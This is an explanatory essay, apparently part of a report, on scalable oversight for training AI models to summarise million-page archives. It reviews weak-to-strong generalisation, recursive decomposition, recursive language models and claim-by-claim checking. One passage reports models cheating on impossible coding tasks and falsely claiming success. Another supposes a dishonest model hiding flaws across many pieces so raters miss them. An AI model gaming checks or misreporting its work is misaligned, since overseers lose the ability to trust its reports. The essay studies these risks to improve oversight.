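Alibaba researchers reported that their models scored higher on long tasks after preference training on short texts. In *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe models that can take in a million tokens. They call human annotation of long tasks "expensive and unreliable", and their preference training used texts of at most 8,192 tokens. They tested three models before and after this training on LongBench-Chat, in which an AI judge marks answers about long documents out of ten. The scores rose from 7.32 to 8.08, from 8.56 to 8.76 and from 7.60 to 8.34. *Instella* (2025) describes a smaller model that also improved on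 long tasks after preference training on texts of up to about 2,000 tokens.

More recent work has mostly been about fine-tuning, where training on short texts can weaken a model's performance on long ones. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes preserving a model's ability to retrieve facts from long texts as a known challenge, and adds a fine-tuning stage that mixes long and short examples. In *Priming* (2026), fine-tuning at 32,000 tokens reduced the long-context performance of models with 8 billion parameters by 3% to 6%. Fine-tuning at 128,000 tokens restored it but lowered performance on short tasks by 2% to 2.5%, a trade-off that disappeared in a model four times larger.

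The type of training data matters as well as its length. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) reports that training on step-by-step reasoning damaged long-range retrieval, while training on ordinary instruction data largely preserved it and often improved it.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing From Short to Long*, ran a controlled test of what short examples need to contain. They hid random codes in long essays and asked a 7-billion-parameter model to find them. Fine-tuning on general chat data alone made the model worse on three of the four versions of the test as the essays grew longer. Adding 800 examples of the task helped, but a model trained on examples containing only the sentence with the code did badly when there was other text to ignore. When the examples also included an essay of about 1,000 tokens, the model stayed above 90% on texts of 32,000 tokens. Training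 with 64,000-token essays worked even better, especially on the hardest version.

These were fine-tuning experiments on a simple search task, so they provide little direct evidence about preferences. But they suggest that a developer who rates short summaries should choose documents in which most of the text isn't worth including, because the same will be true of an archive.

### What "no measured loss" can show

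Meta tested the finished Llama 3 models on long contexts mainly with multiple-choice questions about passages and a search for several planted facts. On the multiple-choice questions, the largest model scored 95.2% on QuALITY and 83.4% on a set about longer texts. It scored 98.1% on the planted facts. An adult can read a typical QuALITY passage in 16 minutes, so that test covers documents short enough for raters to read.

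A question also tells the model what to look for, whereas summarising an archive requires working out which facts matter. A model could correctly answer any question about the residents' 34,000 complaints and still leave the complaints out of its summary.

Benchmarks that do ask for summaries have other weaknesses. Zhu and colleagues used ones that score a summary by how many words it shares, in order, with a reference summary. They note the criticism that a model can do reasonably well on such tests by relying on a document's opening sentences. LongBench-Chat is closer to a rater's judgement, but preference training on short texts should make answers clearer and better organised at any length. That could raise a model's LongBench-Chat score even if the model had learned nothing about what matters in a long document.

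The tests therefore give fair evidence that models can still find and use facts in long texts after training on short comparisons, but very little evidence about coverage. Meta's synthetic summaries don't fill that gap, because anything the earlier model left out of a chunk's summary is also missing from the final one, and the new model learns to leave it out too.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

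One argument for expecting more is that a model has already been trained on a huge amount of text, including many good summaries, so ratings may only need to draw out abilities it already has. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tested this idea at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model in place of the human rater.

They first trained the small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels. It then labelled new examples, with mistakes, and a much larger model (the student) learned from those labels. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

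PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 65% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 5/20, or 25%. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would have a PGR of zero.

| Task | Gap recovered by simple training | Effect of the most useful addition |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80%, with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
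| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps in size | Passing labels up through medium-sized models helped, mainly for large students |
| ChatGPT preference data | About 10%, almost never above 20% | First training the student on the conversations, without the ratings, added 10 to 20 points |

The preference data came from the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models, so the worst result was on the task closest to RLHF. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, because it began to learn the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues concluded that simple RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. Leike, a co-author, later called the result some evidence that RLHF will not scale, but warned that people differ from small models and that the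 argument is only an analogy.

The analogy fits best when raters judge archive summaries without reading the archive and the developer hopes the model will generalise correctly despite their mistakes. That case is harder than the experiment in one respect, because the rater has seen almost none of the input, while the small model had the same input as the student and was only worse at interpreting it. Burns and colleagues also found signs that a student generalises better when its supervisor's errors are hard to imitate, but a preference for polished prose is very easy to imitate.

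Later work has recovered more of the gap, though mainly in small experiments. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude agents search for better methods, using a student model with 4 billion parameters. On chat preferences, two of the researchers spent a week tuning methods by hand, and their best one recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% after 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

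But one of the two methods tested on other tasks failed on code. When the team tried another of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. The agents could also have their work scored against the correct labels whenever they asked, but a developer working on million-page summaries has no such labels.

Some preferences may be impossible to bring out this way. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a theoretical paper from 2026, assumes that the strong model already has the relevant knowledge. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a case where the model lacked it. The experiment defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and gave the model no labels or hint of this rule. A method that had worked on other tasks did no better than guessing. What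 matters in an archive can be just as particular to the client. Lawyers for the displaced residents would want the compensation decisions, while a historian of the ministry might want the change in how officials worded their refusals. The client can put some of this in the instructions, but ratings of unrelated short documents will not supply the rest.

### Easy-to-hard generalisation

A developer who uses only ratings of short documents relies on a different kind of transfer. The labels are mostly right, but the tasks are easier than the ones the model will be used for. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalisation, and the evidence on it is mixed.

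Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, sorted the questions in each of six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, based on how often thousands of language models had answered them correctly. They then trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Training transferred best to neighbouring levels. When the levels were far apart, it sometimes made a model perform worse than it did with no extra training.

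Earlier results were more hopeful. As Kordi and colleagues recount, Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Sun and colleagues found that reward models could generalize to harder problems even where language models fine-tuned on easy data did not. Sun and colleagues' finding matters more for RLHF because RLHF depends on a reward model. Kordi and colleagues tested only fine-tuning.

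A longer source may not make a task harder in the sense these studies use. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty, including question length, had little consistent relation to how hard questions were for models. The bigger concern is that a longer source changes the task. A one-page summary of a 20-page report has one page for every 20 in the original, and most of the important points fit. A 20-page summary of the archive has one page for every 50,000, so the model must leave out thousands of points that would belong in any summary of the documents they came from.

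*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) offers a rough parallel. Most training methods helped models with longer versions of a planning problem, but brought almost no gain, or even a loss, when the same procedure appeared in a different representation. Summarising an archive may fall somewhere between a longer problem and a different representation. Wu and colleagues saw useful transfer from parts of books to whole books, but they had split the work so that each step looked much like the others (discussed in the section on splitting tasks).

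A model can learn the wrong lesson even from correct labels. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that all the easy-to-hard methods it tested performed worse when the data contained a feature more noticeable than truth. Earlier tests used tidier datasets, so their results were probably too optimistic. In short documents, good organisation and accuracy often go together, so a reward model can learn to score organisation instead of accuracy, and the short ratings would not reveal the mistake.

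### Three conditions for transfer

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute set out what a developer has to assume. The paper is about AI agents that do safety research, but its argument applies to any work that people judge badly. It distinguishes the "training proxy", which is the task that people can supervise, from the "true task", which is the one the developer cares about. Here, the training proxy is summarising short documents and the true task is summarising the archive.

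Their first condition is that doing well on the proxy reliably indicates doing well on the true task. This is plausible for accuracy, because a model that has learned to write only what its source supports can apply the same rule to a source of any length. Some claims are exceptions, such as "the ministry never replied", which is easy to support from 20 pages and very hard to support from a million. The condition looks doubtful for coverage, because the model must leave out much more when the source is large.

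Second, the link between the two tasks must still hold when the model moves from training to real use. If a developer tests the link on collections of news reports, where important events appear many times, a model could learn to treat repetition as a sign of importance. In a ministry's records, routine forms may appear most often, while the decision that ruined a family may appear only once.

The third condition is that the model's performance also carries over from small tasks to large ones. The archive is 400 million tokens long, 400 times what the Qwen models can take in at once, so a model has to search it or read it in pieces. Ratings of summaries that a model wrote with the whole document in its context are weak evidence of whether it will search well or stop at the right point.

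Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the last two conditions, partly because developers can continue training on data from real use. That remedy is much weaker here because nobody can rate the archive summaries that a deployed model produces. Further training on them would bring back the uninformed ratings that this option was meant to avoid.

They also give little weight to models' success at writing, because people can judge writing reliably. To justify trust in a proxy, a developer needs either a theory that predicts how the model will generalise or a way to evaluate the true task. No such theory exists yet for long summaries.

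### Two readings of current practice

Developers may get by with short comparisons because RLHF generalises well. A model would then learn from 20-page texts what people want from an assistant and apply it to longer ones. The gains that Yang and colleagues report fit this explanation, as does the fact that people find long-context models useful.

The other explanation is that developers have neglected scalable oversight, or tried it and found it too expensive. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) supports the part about expense. It says reinforcement learning used only short texts because long ones need too much computation and few reward models could score them suitably. It also reports that short training still helped on long tasks, but doesn't give this as a reason for the choice.

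The two explanations can both be partly true, and the published results contain too little informed human judgement of long work to tell them apart. Collecting some more is affordable. Reading a million tokens, or about 2,500 pages, takes 52 hours at 240 words a minute and costs about $1,040 at $20 an hour. A hundred comparisons, each on a different collection of that size, would cost roughly $104,000. If a reward model trained on short texts agreed with raters 73% of the time on those texts, a hundred long comparisons would be enough to show whether its agreement had fallen to chance on long work.

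If it had not, a developer might need only a modest number of long ratings to correct the remaining errors. The archive would still be 400 times larger than the test material, but a good result would be much better evidence than a search for planted facts.

### Signs of failure and reasonable uses

A developer can detect some failures without anyone reading the archive. They can give the model the same files in a different order. If the summary's main topics change, the model is choosing them partly by position. They can also compare the summary with a log of the pages the model opened, to find records that the summary describes as reviewed but the model never read.

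False claims of this kind are a realistic risk because models can behave worse as tasks get harder. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests of two 2026 models, since superseded, on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. A model that is honest about 20 pages it can read may not be honest about a document too long for it to finish.

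Leike suggests adding a flaw to an output and checking whether the evaluator prefers the original. For example, a developer could remove the compensation decisions from an archive summary and see whether the reward model's score falls. He warns that it is hard to make these flaws resemble natural ones, so a reward model that passes could still miss the omissions a summarising model makes.

Training only on ratings of short documents is reasonable for qualities that raters can see at any length, such as clear prose, useful page references and plainly admitting when records conflict. It is also reasonable when the summary is only a guide to the archive and readers will open the cited pages before acting. But if a court or compensation board will use the summary in place of the records, its coverage matters too much to train the model only on ratings of 20-page documents.

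## Splitting a large task into pieces that people can judge

Raters can judge pieces of the archive itself instead of other, shorter documents. A developer cuts the million pages into passages short enough to read, has a model summarise each one, and then has it summarise the summaries. No rater needs to read more than a few pages. The hard part is combining the pieces, because a summary of the whole archive can be bad even when raters approved of every step.

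In 2018, OpenAI and DeepMind each set out the general idea in a proposal. Wu and colleagues drew on both for their book project.

### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts with a person who can't answer a hard question alone but can split it into easier ones. The person writes a subquestion, and a copy of the current model answers it. After a fixed number of these exchanges, the person uses the answers to reply to the original question. The model then trains on that reply, so it learns to answer directly a question that had required a person and several copies of the model. In the next round, the improved model answers the subquestions.

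At first the model answers at random, so a person working with copies of it can manage only what the person could do alone. The model learns those easy answers, which lets the person delegate easy questions and attempt slightly harder ones. The model still has something to learn as long as the team does a little better than a single copy of the model, even if the team is inefficient.

The person never has to read the whole source. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a hundred-page design document and a question about its largest risks. Someone may be able to split that question after looking at small parts of the document, and keep splitting until each subquestion depends on a single fact. The person applies his or her values when combining the answers. In an archive summary, for example, the person would decide at this stage how much space the residents' account deserves compared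 with the ministry's.

The paper's experiments were much simpler. Christiano and colleagues used five puzzles with computable answers, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A hand-written program split up the puzzles in place of a person. The model learned almost as quickly as it did from correct answers, and it needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program instead of tens of millions of solved examples. But as the paper acknowledges, the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

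### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) splits up the work of judging. A first model learns from ordinary human ratings. It then helps people rate a second model that does a harder task, the second helps them rate a third, and so on. At each stage, a reward model learns from the assisted ratings, just as it learns from unassisted ratings in ordinary RLHF.

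One example is a model that writes fantasy novels. Reading every novel would take too long, so a helper summarises the plot, checks the grammar, describes how the characters develop and assesses the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel. Most educated people could do them, so people can also judge whether the helper did them well.

In iterated amplification as Christiano and colleagues tested it, a person and copies of the model write an answer for the model to imitate. In recursive reward modelling, the model writes its own answer, and a person scores it with a helper. The model can therefore produce work that neither the person nor the helper could have written, but it can also exploit any gap in their judging. Leike and colleagues warn that if the helpers leave one aspect of the work unexamined, training may push that aspect in an arbitrary direction. They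 suggest having one model propose how to divide up the evaluation and another point out what the division omits. They leave open whether a helper's small mistakes lead to larger ones in the next model.

The two methods overlap. Leike and colleagues call their method an instance of iterated amplification, and Christiano and colleagues expected that many applications would use the team's judgement as a reward rather than as an example to copy.

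### How Wu and colleagues summarised novels

The book project used the simplest possible split. A short program cuts a novel into pieces of about 600 tokens, and the model summarises each piece in at most 128 tokens. The program then joins 10 to 13 of these summaries in order, and the model summarises the result in at most 192 tokens. At higher levels the program joins up to eight summaries at a time, and the limit is 384 tokens. An average book produces about 200 leaf tasks, one for each piece of the original text, and 20 tasks at the first level of combining. It usually takes two more levels to reach a summary of the whole book. Every task is summarisation, so a single model does them all.

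A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so the model also receives earlier summaries from the same level, as many as fit in GPT-3's 2,048-token context window.

Raters wrote or compared summaries for one task at a time. For a combining task, they read the joined summaries and judged the new summary only against those, not against the book. They assessed accuracy, coverage and coherence, and at higher levels they also considered whether the summary described larger themes instead of listing events. They judged how good each summary was for its length, as if it had a fixed word limit.

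Raters first worked only on leaf tasks from the opening section of each book, because combining poor summaries would have wasted their time. Once the leaf summaries looked reasonable, Wu and colleagues added the first combining task, and later the tasks from the rest of the book. This order also limited the problem of shifting inputs. Whenever training changes the model, its leaf summaries change too, so the combining tasks receive input unlike anything the model has trained on, and this mismatch is worse at higher levels.

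Each task had its own reward, so training did not penalise a leaf summary for dropping a detail that the final summary needed.

### What readers of the whole books thought

For the final test, Wu and colleagues took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two raters read each book, and each wrote a summary. They then scored the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7.

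In OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), the best model's summaries were much worse on average than human-written ones. Still, over 15% of them scored 5 and over 5% scored 6, which is similar to the human average. The two readers agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better, slightly more often than raters had agreed about summaries of Reddit posts.

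The readers' most common complaint was that the model confused characters and credited them with each other's actions. It also missed the point of some books, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Summaries of non-fiction scored higher, with the six non-fiction books ranking first, second, fourth, fifth, seventh and eleventh by average score. That is mildly encouraging for a ministry's records, but an archive, unlike a non-fiction book, has no author who has already decided what matters and usually says so.

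A model trained only on tasks from each book's opening section did about as well as one trained on tasks from the whole book, and the last large model trained on whole-book tasks was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suggest several possible causes. Raters agreed less often when the summaries they had to combine were incoherent, which made the ratings noisier. Leaf tasks made up only about a third of the reinforcement learning tasks, but they are the great majority in a real book. The team also could not rule out a bug.

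A developer who wants to summarise an archive may not need ratings from every level, because skill learned on the lower tasks carried over to the higher ones. But the choice of what to keep in the final summary happens at the top level, and ratings there did not measurably improve that choice.

### The same method on a million pages

At about 400 million tokens, the archive would make some 667,000 leaves of 600 tokens each. If the program joins 13 summaries the first time and eight each time after that, the number of summaries falls to about 51,000, then 6,400, 800, 100, 13, 2 and finally 1. With the leaf summary and these seven levels of combining, a fact has to be kept through eight summarising steps to reach the top.

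If each step keeps the fact with probability p, independently of the others, the fact survives all eight steps with probability p⁸, which is 43% for p = 0.9 and 85% for p = 0.98. For a novel, which takes four steps, the figures would be 66% and 92%. These values of p are illustrative, and they refer to a fact that belongs in the final summary, since a good summary leaves out nearly everything else. Real steps are also not independent, since a minister's resignation might survive every step while a decision that looks routine on its own page could be dropped at the first.

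With a 384-token limit, the top summary would also fill only about one page. To get 20 pages, the developer would have to allow longer summaries near the top or stop summarizing early. The 13 summaries two levels down fill at most about 12 pages, and stopping there removes two steps, which raises the 43% to 53%.

Splitting the task makes training practical. At four minutes per comparison, raters would need 133 hours to compare summaries of 2,000 passages, while comparisons on 2,000 whole archives would take 42 million hours. The number of ratings needed depends on how varied the passages are, not on how long the archive is.

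Certifying one finished summary by checking every leaf summary would take about 44,000 hours at four minutes a leaf, more than twice as long as reading the archive. Raters can check a sample instead. Checking a thousand leaves would take 67 hours and would show how often the model drops something that looks important within the passage being summarized, but not how often it drops something that matters to the archive as a whole.

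### Why the rater's reading time sets the size of a piece

GPT-3 needed short pieces because it couldn't take in long ones. Some models can now take in a million tokens at once, so the archive would need only 400 leaves. If the model summarised each leaf in 2,000 tokens, or five pages, the summaries would total 800,000 tokens, and one more step could turn them into the final 20 pages.

| | 600-token leaves | Million-token leaves |
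|---|---|---|
| Leaves in the archive | 667,000 | 400 |
| Summarising steps | 8 | 2 |
| Survival of a fact if p = 0.9 (illustrative) | 43% | 81% |
| Survival of a fact if p = 0.98 (illustrative) | 85% | 96% |
| Length of a leaf summary relative to its source | About a fifth | One five-hundredth |
| Time for a person to read one leaf | 2.5 minutes | 52 hours |

The survival figures for million-token leaves are probably too high because they assume that p stays the same, even though the model has to discard far more at each step. Models also get worse at using a text as it grows, even when it fits in their context window. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) found that GPT-5's performance fell steeply with length on tasks that required it to use most of the text.

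Even so, two steps are likely to lose less than eight, and a developer who cared only about the model would choose the large leaves, but an unaided rater can't judge them. The book project's upper limit of 26,000 hours would cover reading only 500 such leaves, and the combining step would take a rater another 42 hours to read. As long as training depends on unaided raters, a person has to be able to read a leaf in minutes, however much the model can take in. In hindsight, Wu and colleagues thought even 600 tokens was too long, because their reward model worked less well on those passages than on shorter Reddit posts.

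A developer could have people rate small leaves and then run the model on large ones. This reduces the number of steps, but it relies on the model to apply what it learned from a page and a half to 2,500 pages, which again raises doubts about transfer from short work to long.

### What goes wrong, and who could notice

Mistakes accumulate from one level to the next. In the puzzles that Christiano and colleagues used, accuracy fell slightly with each extra layer of splitting, because a correct answer required several correct subanswers. In the book project, whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than the summaries from any single level. Raters can miss inherited mistakes because they judge each summary against its input. If a leaf summary gives the wrong name for the official who stopped the compensation payments, a rater at the next level will mark a summary that repeats the name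 as accurate. The mistake becomes visible only when somebody compares the final summary with the source. Wu and colleagues could make that comparison because their raters had read the books.

Other mistakes start with a passage that is misleading on its own. In one scene of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only the short passage and reported that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A rater who saw only that passage might well have approved the summary. Official letters often use phrases like "the measure agreed in March", which can refer to a file anywhere in the archive. Summaries of earlier text help less in an archive than in a novel. GPT-3 had room for about ten full-length leaf summaries, covering roughly the previous 15 pages. Current models have room for many more, but the file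 that explains a letter may be far away or come later.

Thousands of similar details can disappear from the final summary, just as the scattered hints of a novel's theme can, even when no individual summary contains a mistake. This is the hardest failure to notice. Suppose the 34,000 complaints from displaced residents are spread evenly through the archive, one to a leaf. About one leaf in 20 then contains a complaint, and a group of 13 leaf summaries contains fewer than one on average. At the first level of combining, a complaint appears as a single routine item among a dozen other matters, so the model reasonably leaves it out. The same thing happens in tens of thousands of groups, and the complaints never reach the top, even though raters could give every one of those summaries full marks.

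All this assumes that the model is honest. A dishonest model could spread a flaw over so many pieces that nobody can find it. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in debates between models.

### Keeping the original text in view

A rater can catch a mistake inherited from a lower summary only by looking at the source. Wu and colleagues considered having raters judge each summary against the full stretch of text it covered, using the lower summaries as a guide and opening the original when the summaries conflicted. That would have been closer to recursive reward modelling. They decided against it because GPT-3 couldn't take in enough text and it would have complicated the software and the raters' work. Longer context windows have removed the first obstacle.

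A rater who doubts a claim in the final summary can also trace it down the finished tree to the passage it came from. On the archive, that would mean reading about 10,000 tokens of summaries and source text, which would take roughly half an hour. Raters can't find what the model left out this way, because tracing starts from a claim that is in the summary.

In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) gave the source text to the model instead. At each level, the model received the summaries from the level below and selected passages from the original. They tested several versions on American court records and recent novels, each over 100,000 tokens long, using Llama 3.1 models and 8,000-token pieces.

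The best version picked out key sentences from the original text and used them to support the summaries. On novels, with the larger model, it scored 45.6 out of 100 on a measure that compares individual facts with an expert's summary, while plain merging scored 42.2. A version that replaced the summaries with original sentences scored only 23.5. Original passages tend to describe one event at length, which leaves no room for other events.

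Ou and Lapata also checked the claims in several summaries of one novel by hand. They found 72.7% of claims correct with supporting passages and 59.1% with plain merging. These percentages could come from as few as 22 claims per summary, in which case the gap is only three claims. But the direction makes sense and agrees with the automatic scores. No rater used the passages in these experiments, but the passages would probably help raters too. A person judging a combined summary could check it against some of the ministry's own words.

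The benefit of supporting passages would shrink over seven levels. At each level, the model chooses passages only from those kept at the level below, so it cannot recover one that was dropped earlier. Supporting passages therefore make the remaining facts more accurate, but they don't restore a complaint that the model dropped at the first level.

### Letting questions decide the split

Christiano, who also worked on the book project, agreed that its fixed split was too simple and later said that the team should probably have gone straight to something more complicated. In his example, a character appears in the second chapter but not in the summary of the first. The model summarising the second chapter should be able to find out who the character is by querying a model that was given the first chapter. He accepts that many problems will not divide so cleanly, but he thinks the alternative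 is worse, because without better ways of splitting tasks, developers who train models on work that people can't judge will have to use whatever is easy to measure.

A small experiment in the book project supports him, because the model kept far more of the relevant information when it had the question in front of it. Without further training, Wu and colleagues took 100 questions about books and film scripts and reran the whole tree for each one, with the question attached to every step. At each step, the model answered the question if it could and otherwise summarised whatever was relevant to it. The text at the top answered 29 questions correctly, against 10 for ordinary summaries.

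With a question such as "how many residents complained, and how many got a reply?", the complaints scattered through the archive would be counted rather than treated as clutter. Each question would require about 725,000 summarising tasks, which would use computation but not raters' time. But somebody has to think of the question, and a rater who knew nothing of the case might not ask what the displaced residents' lawyers would.

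Newer systems let the model choose how to split the text. In Zhang and colleagues' recursive language models, the text stays in a programming environment outside the model. The model starts with little more than the text's length and opening words. It then writes code to search the text, split it and call a language model on the pieces, and uses the results to decide what to do next.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 this way on collections of 6 to 11 million tokens, far more than it could take in directly. It answered 91.3% of questions correctly, at an average cost of 99 cents each. A version that couldn't call a model on the pieces still scored 88%, so most of the success came from keeping the text outside the model and searching it. The calls mattered more on OOLONG, a benchmark where the answer depends on nearly every line. Judging what matters most in an archive is more like that than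 like a search. On OOLONG, GPT-5 scored 44% alone, 36% with code but no calls, and 56% with both.

On a task that required comparing nearly every pair of entries in a text, the score rose from 0.1 to 58 out of 100. Finding two documents that contradict each other requires the same kind of comparison, but the text in that task was only 32,000 tokens long. The archive's 667,000 leaves form about 222 billion pairs, so a model would have to select the pairs that seem worth comparing.

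More layers of calls don't always help. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated two of the tests with other models, with 20 questions per condition. On OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 went from 0% alone to 42.1% with one layer, then fell to 33.7% with two. Kimi K2 scored 86.6% alone, and each added layer lowered its score. In debugging notes, Wang traces a zero score for DeepSeek to answers in the wrong format, so some of its gain may not reflect better reading. Zhang and colleagues found that extra layers helped GPT-5 on the pairs task but hurt a weaker model on OOLONG, because the weaker model made more coding errors and passed them on. Stronger models may well handle more layers, but none of these tests involved writing a summary or used human raters.

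One of Wang's examples shows how splitting a task can cut a model off from its source text. Someone had planted a "magic number" in a long text. With two layers of calls, DeepSeek ignored the text and listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which it knew from training. Wu and colleagues had seen a similar error when they changed the characters' names in a Harry Potter book and the model put Voldemort's name back. A rater can easily catch this error in the summary of a single passage, where the name plainly doesn't appear in the passage, but not in the final summary of an archive nobody has read.

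With recursive language models, raters also have to judge whether the model searched the material well enough. A fixed split makes the program visit every page, but a model that writes its own searches may never open most pages, and a search for "complaint" will miss a letter headed "petition". *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes how each call works on its part of the problem in a separate context and returns only its answer. The model that made the call therefore can't see what the search missed, and neither can a rater who reads only those answers. To judge coverage, the rater would also have to examine the searches and consider what a sensible archivist would have looked for.

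### Experts who judge only their own field

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) divides the judging among specialists rather than dividing the work as Wu and colleagues did. The method is for questions with several possible answers, each belonging to a different field. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can say that it isn't the heart.

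For each question, the developer picks one of the K fields at random and asks its expert whether the answer lies there. A yes gives the correct answer, and a no rules out one option. The developer can estimate a model's accuracy, A, even from the noes alone. A correct model answer never matches the option that the expert ruled out. A wrong one matches it with probability 1/(K − 1), because the expert ruled out one of the K − 1 wrong options at random. If q is the share of the model's answers that avoid the ruled-out option, then

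A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options and q = 0.9, the model's accuracy is 70%. Each "no" contains less information than a correct answer. With K options and an accuracy of A, the developer therefore needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many "no" answers as correct answers for an equally precise estimate. That is nearly four times as many in this example, and 71 times as many with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%.

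Yin and colleagues tested the estimates on medical, financial and general benchmarks. The estimates came close to the true accuracy, especially when combined with a few known answers. However, the yes and no judgements came from answer keys rather than from real experts, who sometimes make mistakes or disagree about where their fields end.

For the archive, the method could test some factual claims. Suppose a summary says that the finance department stopped the compensation payments, and the decision could only have come from finance, housing, the legal office or the minister's own staff. A retired official from each office could say whether the decision came from there. The officials would need to know their files already, because reading even a quarter of the archive takes 5,200 hours. The method couldn't test whether 20 pages are the right ones to select, because that question doesn't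 have four possible answers, one for each office.

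## Checking a finished summary for false claims and omissions

A rater can also start from the finished 20-page summary, however the model produced it. Reading the archive would take one person ten years, but the summary makes only a few hundred claims, which a rater can look up in days. First, the rater or a model breaks the summary into single claims. The rater then traces each claim to passages in the archive and judges whether they support it. Checking for omissions requires a separate test that starts from the archive.

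### Breaking the summary into single claims

Researchers have seldom asked people to judge long summaries. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more and found that 73% had no human evaluation of them. 62% used no raters, and another 11% used them only on short summaries. Of the 44 papers that used raters on long summaries, 37 had them judge each summary as a whole.

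The team then compared that approach with finer judgements on 120 summaries. When raters scored whole summaries of science-fiction stories out of 100, their scores for the same summary had an average standard deviation of 18.5 points. When they instead marked each clause as supported or not, and the team averaged the answers, the spread fell to 6.8. For biomedical articles it fell from 11.8 to 7.3. The spread fell partly because an average of many yes-or-no answers is steadier than one overall impression. But developers need steadier scores, and clause-level answers also show where the errors are.

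People also tend to be too generous when they judge a summary as a whole. A summary is fully accurate only if every sentence is, but people seem to approve one when most of it is right. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five models check each sentence of summaries that people had labelled faithful. Depending on the benchmark, between 2% and 40% of these summaries contained a sentence that all five models rejected. A person checked 78 of the rejected sentences against the sources and confirmed that 61 were false. These summaries averaged between two and nine sentences, and people are presumably more tempted to approve 20 pages that are mostly correct.

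Each claim has to make sense on its own, so "He refused it in March" becomes "The minister refused the residents' request for compensation in March 1974". A sentence such as "the minister refused because the treasury objected" has to be split into a refusal, an objection and a causal link, because the archive may support only the first two. Models can do this splitting. In *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 extracted claims from summaries of novels, and all 100 of the claims checked by hand matched the summaries.

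### Tracing claims and judging support

A checker has to trace each claim back to an original page, not a lower-level summary, because repeatedly merging summaries can amplify fabricated claims, as Ou and Lapata warn.

Raters also need a rule for what counts as support. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written expert reports, requires the cited document to contain the core facts clearly and directly. Krishna and colleagues also accept claims that the source heavily implies. Under the second rule, a letter in which the minister "regrets that funds are unavailable" supports the claim that he refused to pay compensation, but under the first it may not. The developer should choose a rule before checking starts, because the choice changes the error rate.

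*CompareDR* (2026), another benchmark for long reports, separates two questions that raters easily confuse, whether the cited source supports a claim and whether the claim is true. Evidence found elsewhere doesn't make a bad citation good, a source that supports half a claim counts only as partial support, and a source that nobody can open doesn't count as contradicting the claim. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) shows why both judgements are useful. One AI-written financial report gave the correct price of a takeover but cited a web page that had never existed. Another said that a British regulator had closed an investigation in February 2024, while the cited page gave the date as 3 November. In the benchmark's tests of such reports, 10% to 20% of claims could not be verified from their citations.

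A claim without a usable reference is much harder to check. In a 2025 study of book summaries, *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, 95% of the false claims added something that was not in the source, and only 5% distorted something that was. A rater can disprove a distortion by finding the right passage, but an invented claim has no such passage, and searching a million pages without finding support for it proves little. The sensible rule is to require the model to cite a page for each claim and to mark any claim without one as unsupported, so that the model does the searching instead of the rater.

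### Raters who had already read the book

To avoid paying people to read whole books, Kim and colleagues hired 14 people who had already read recently published novels for pleasure. These raters checked summaries that five models had written of 26 of the novels, which averaged 121,000 tokens. A rater spent about 11 hours on each set of five summaries and was paid $200 for it. The whole project cost $5,200 and covered 3,158 claims. Raters who knew the book and had its text open therefore took about 5.4 minutes per claim.

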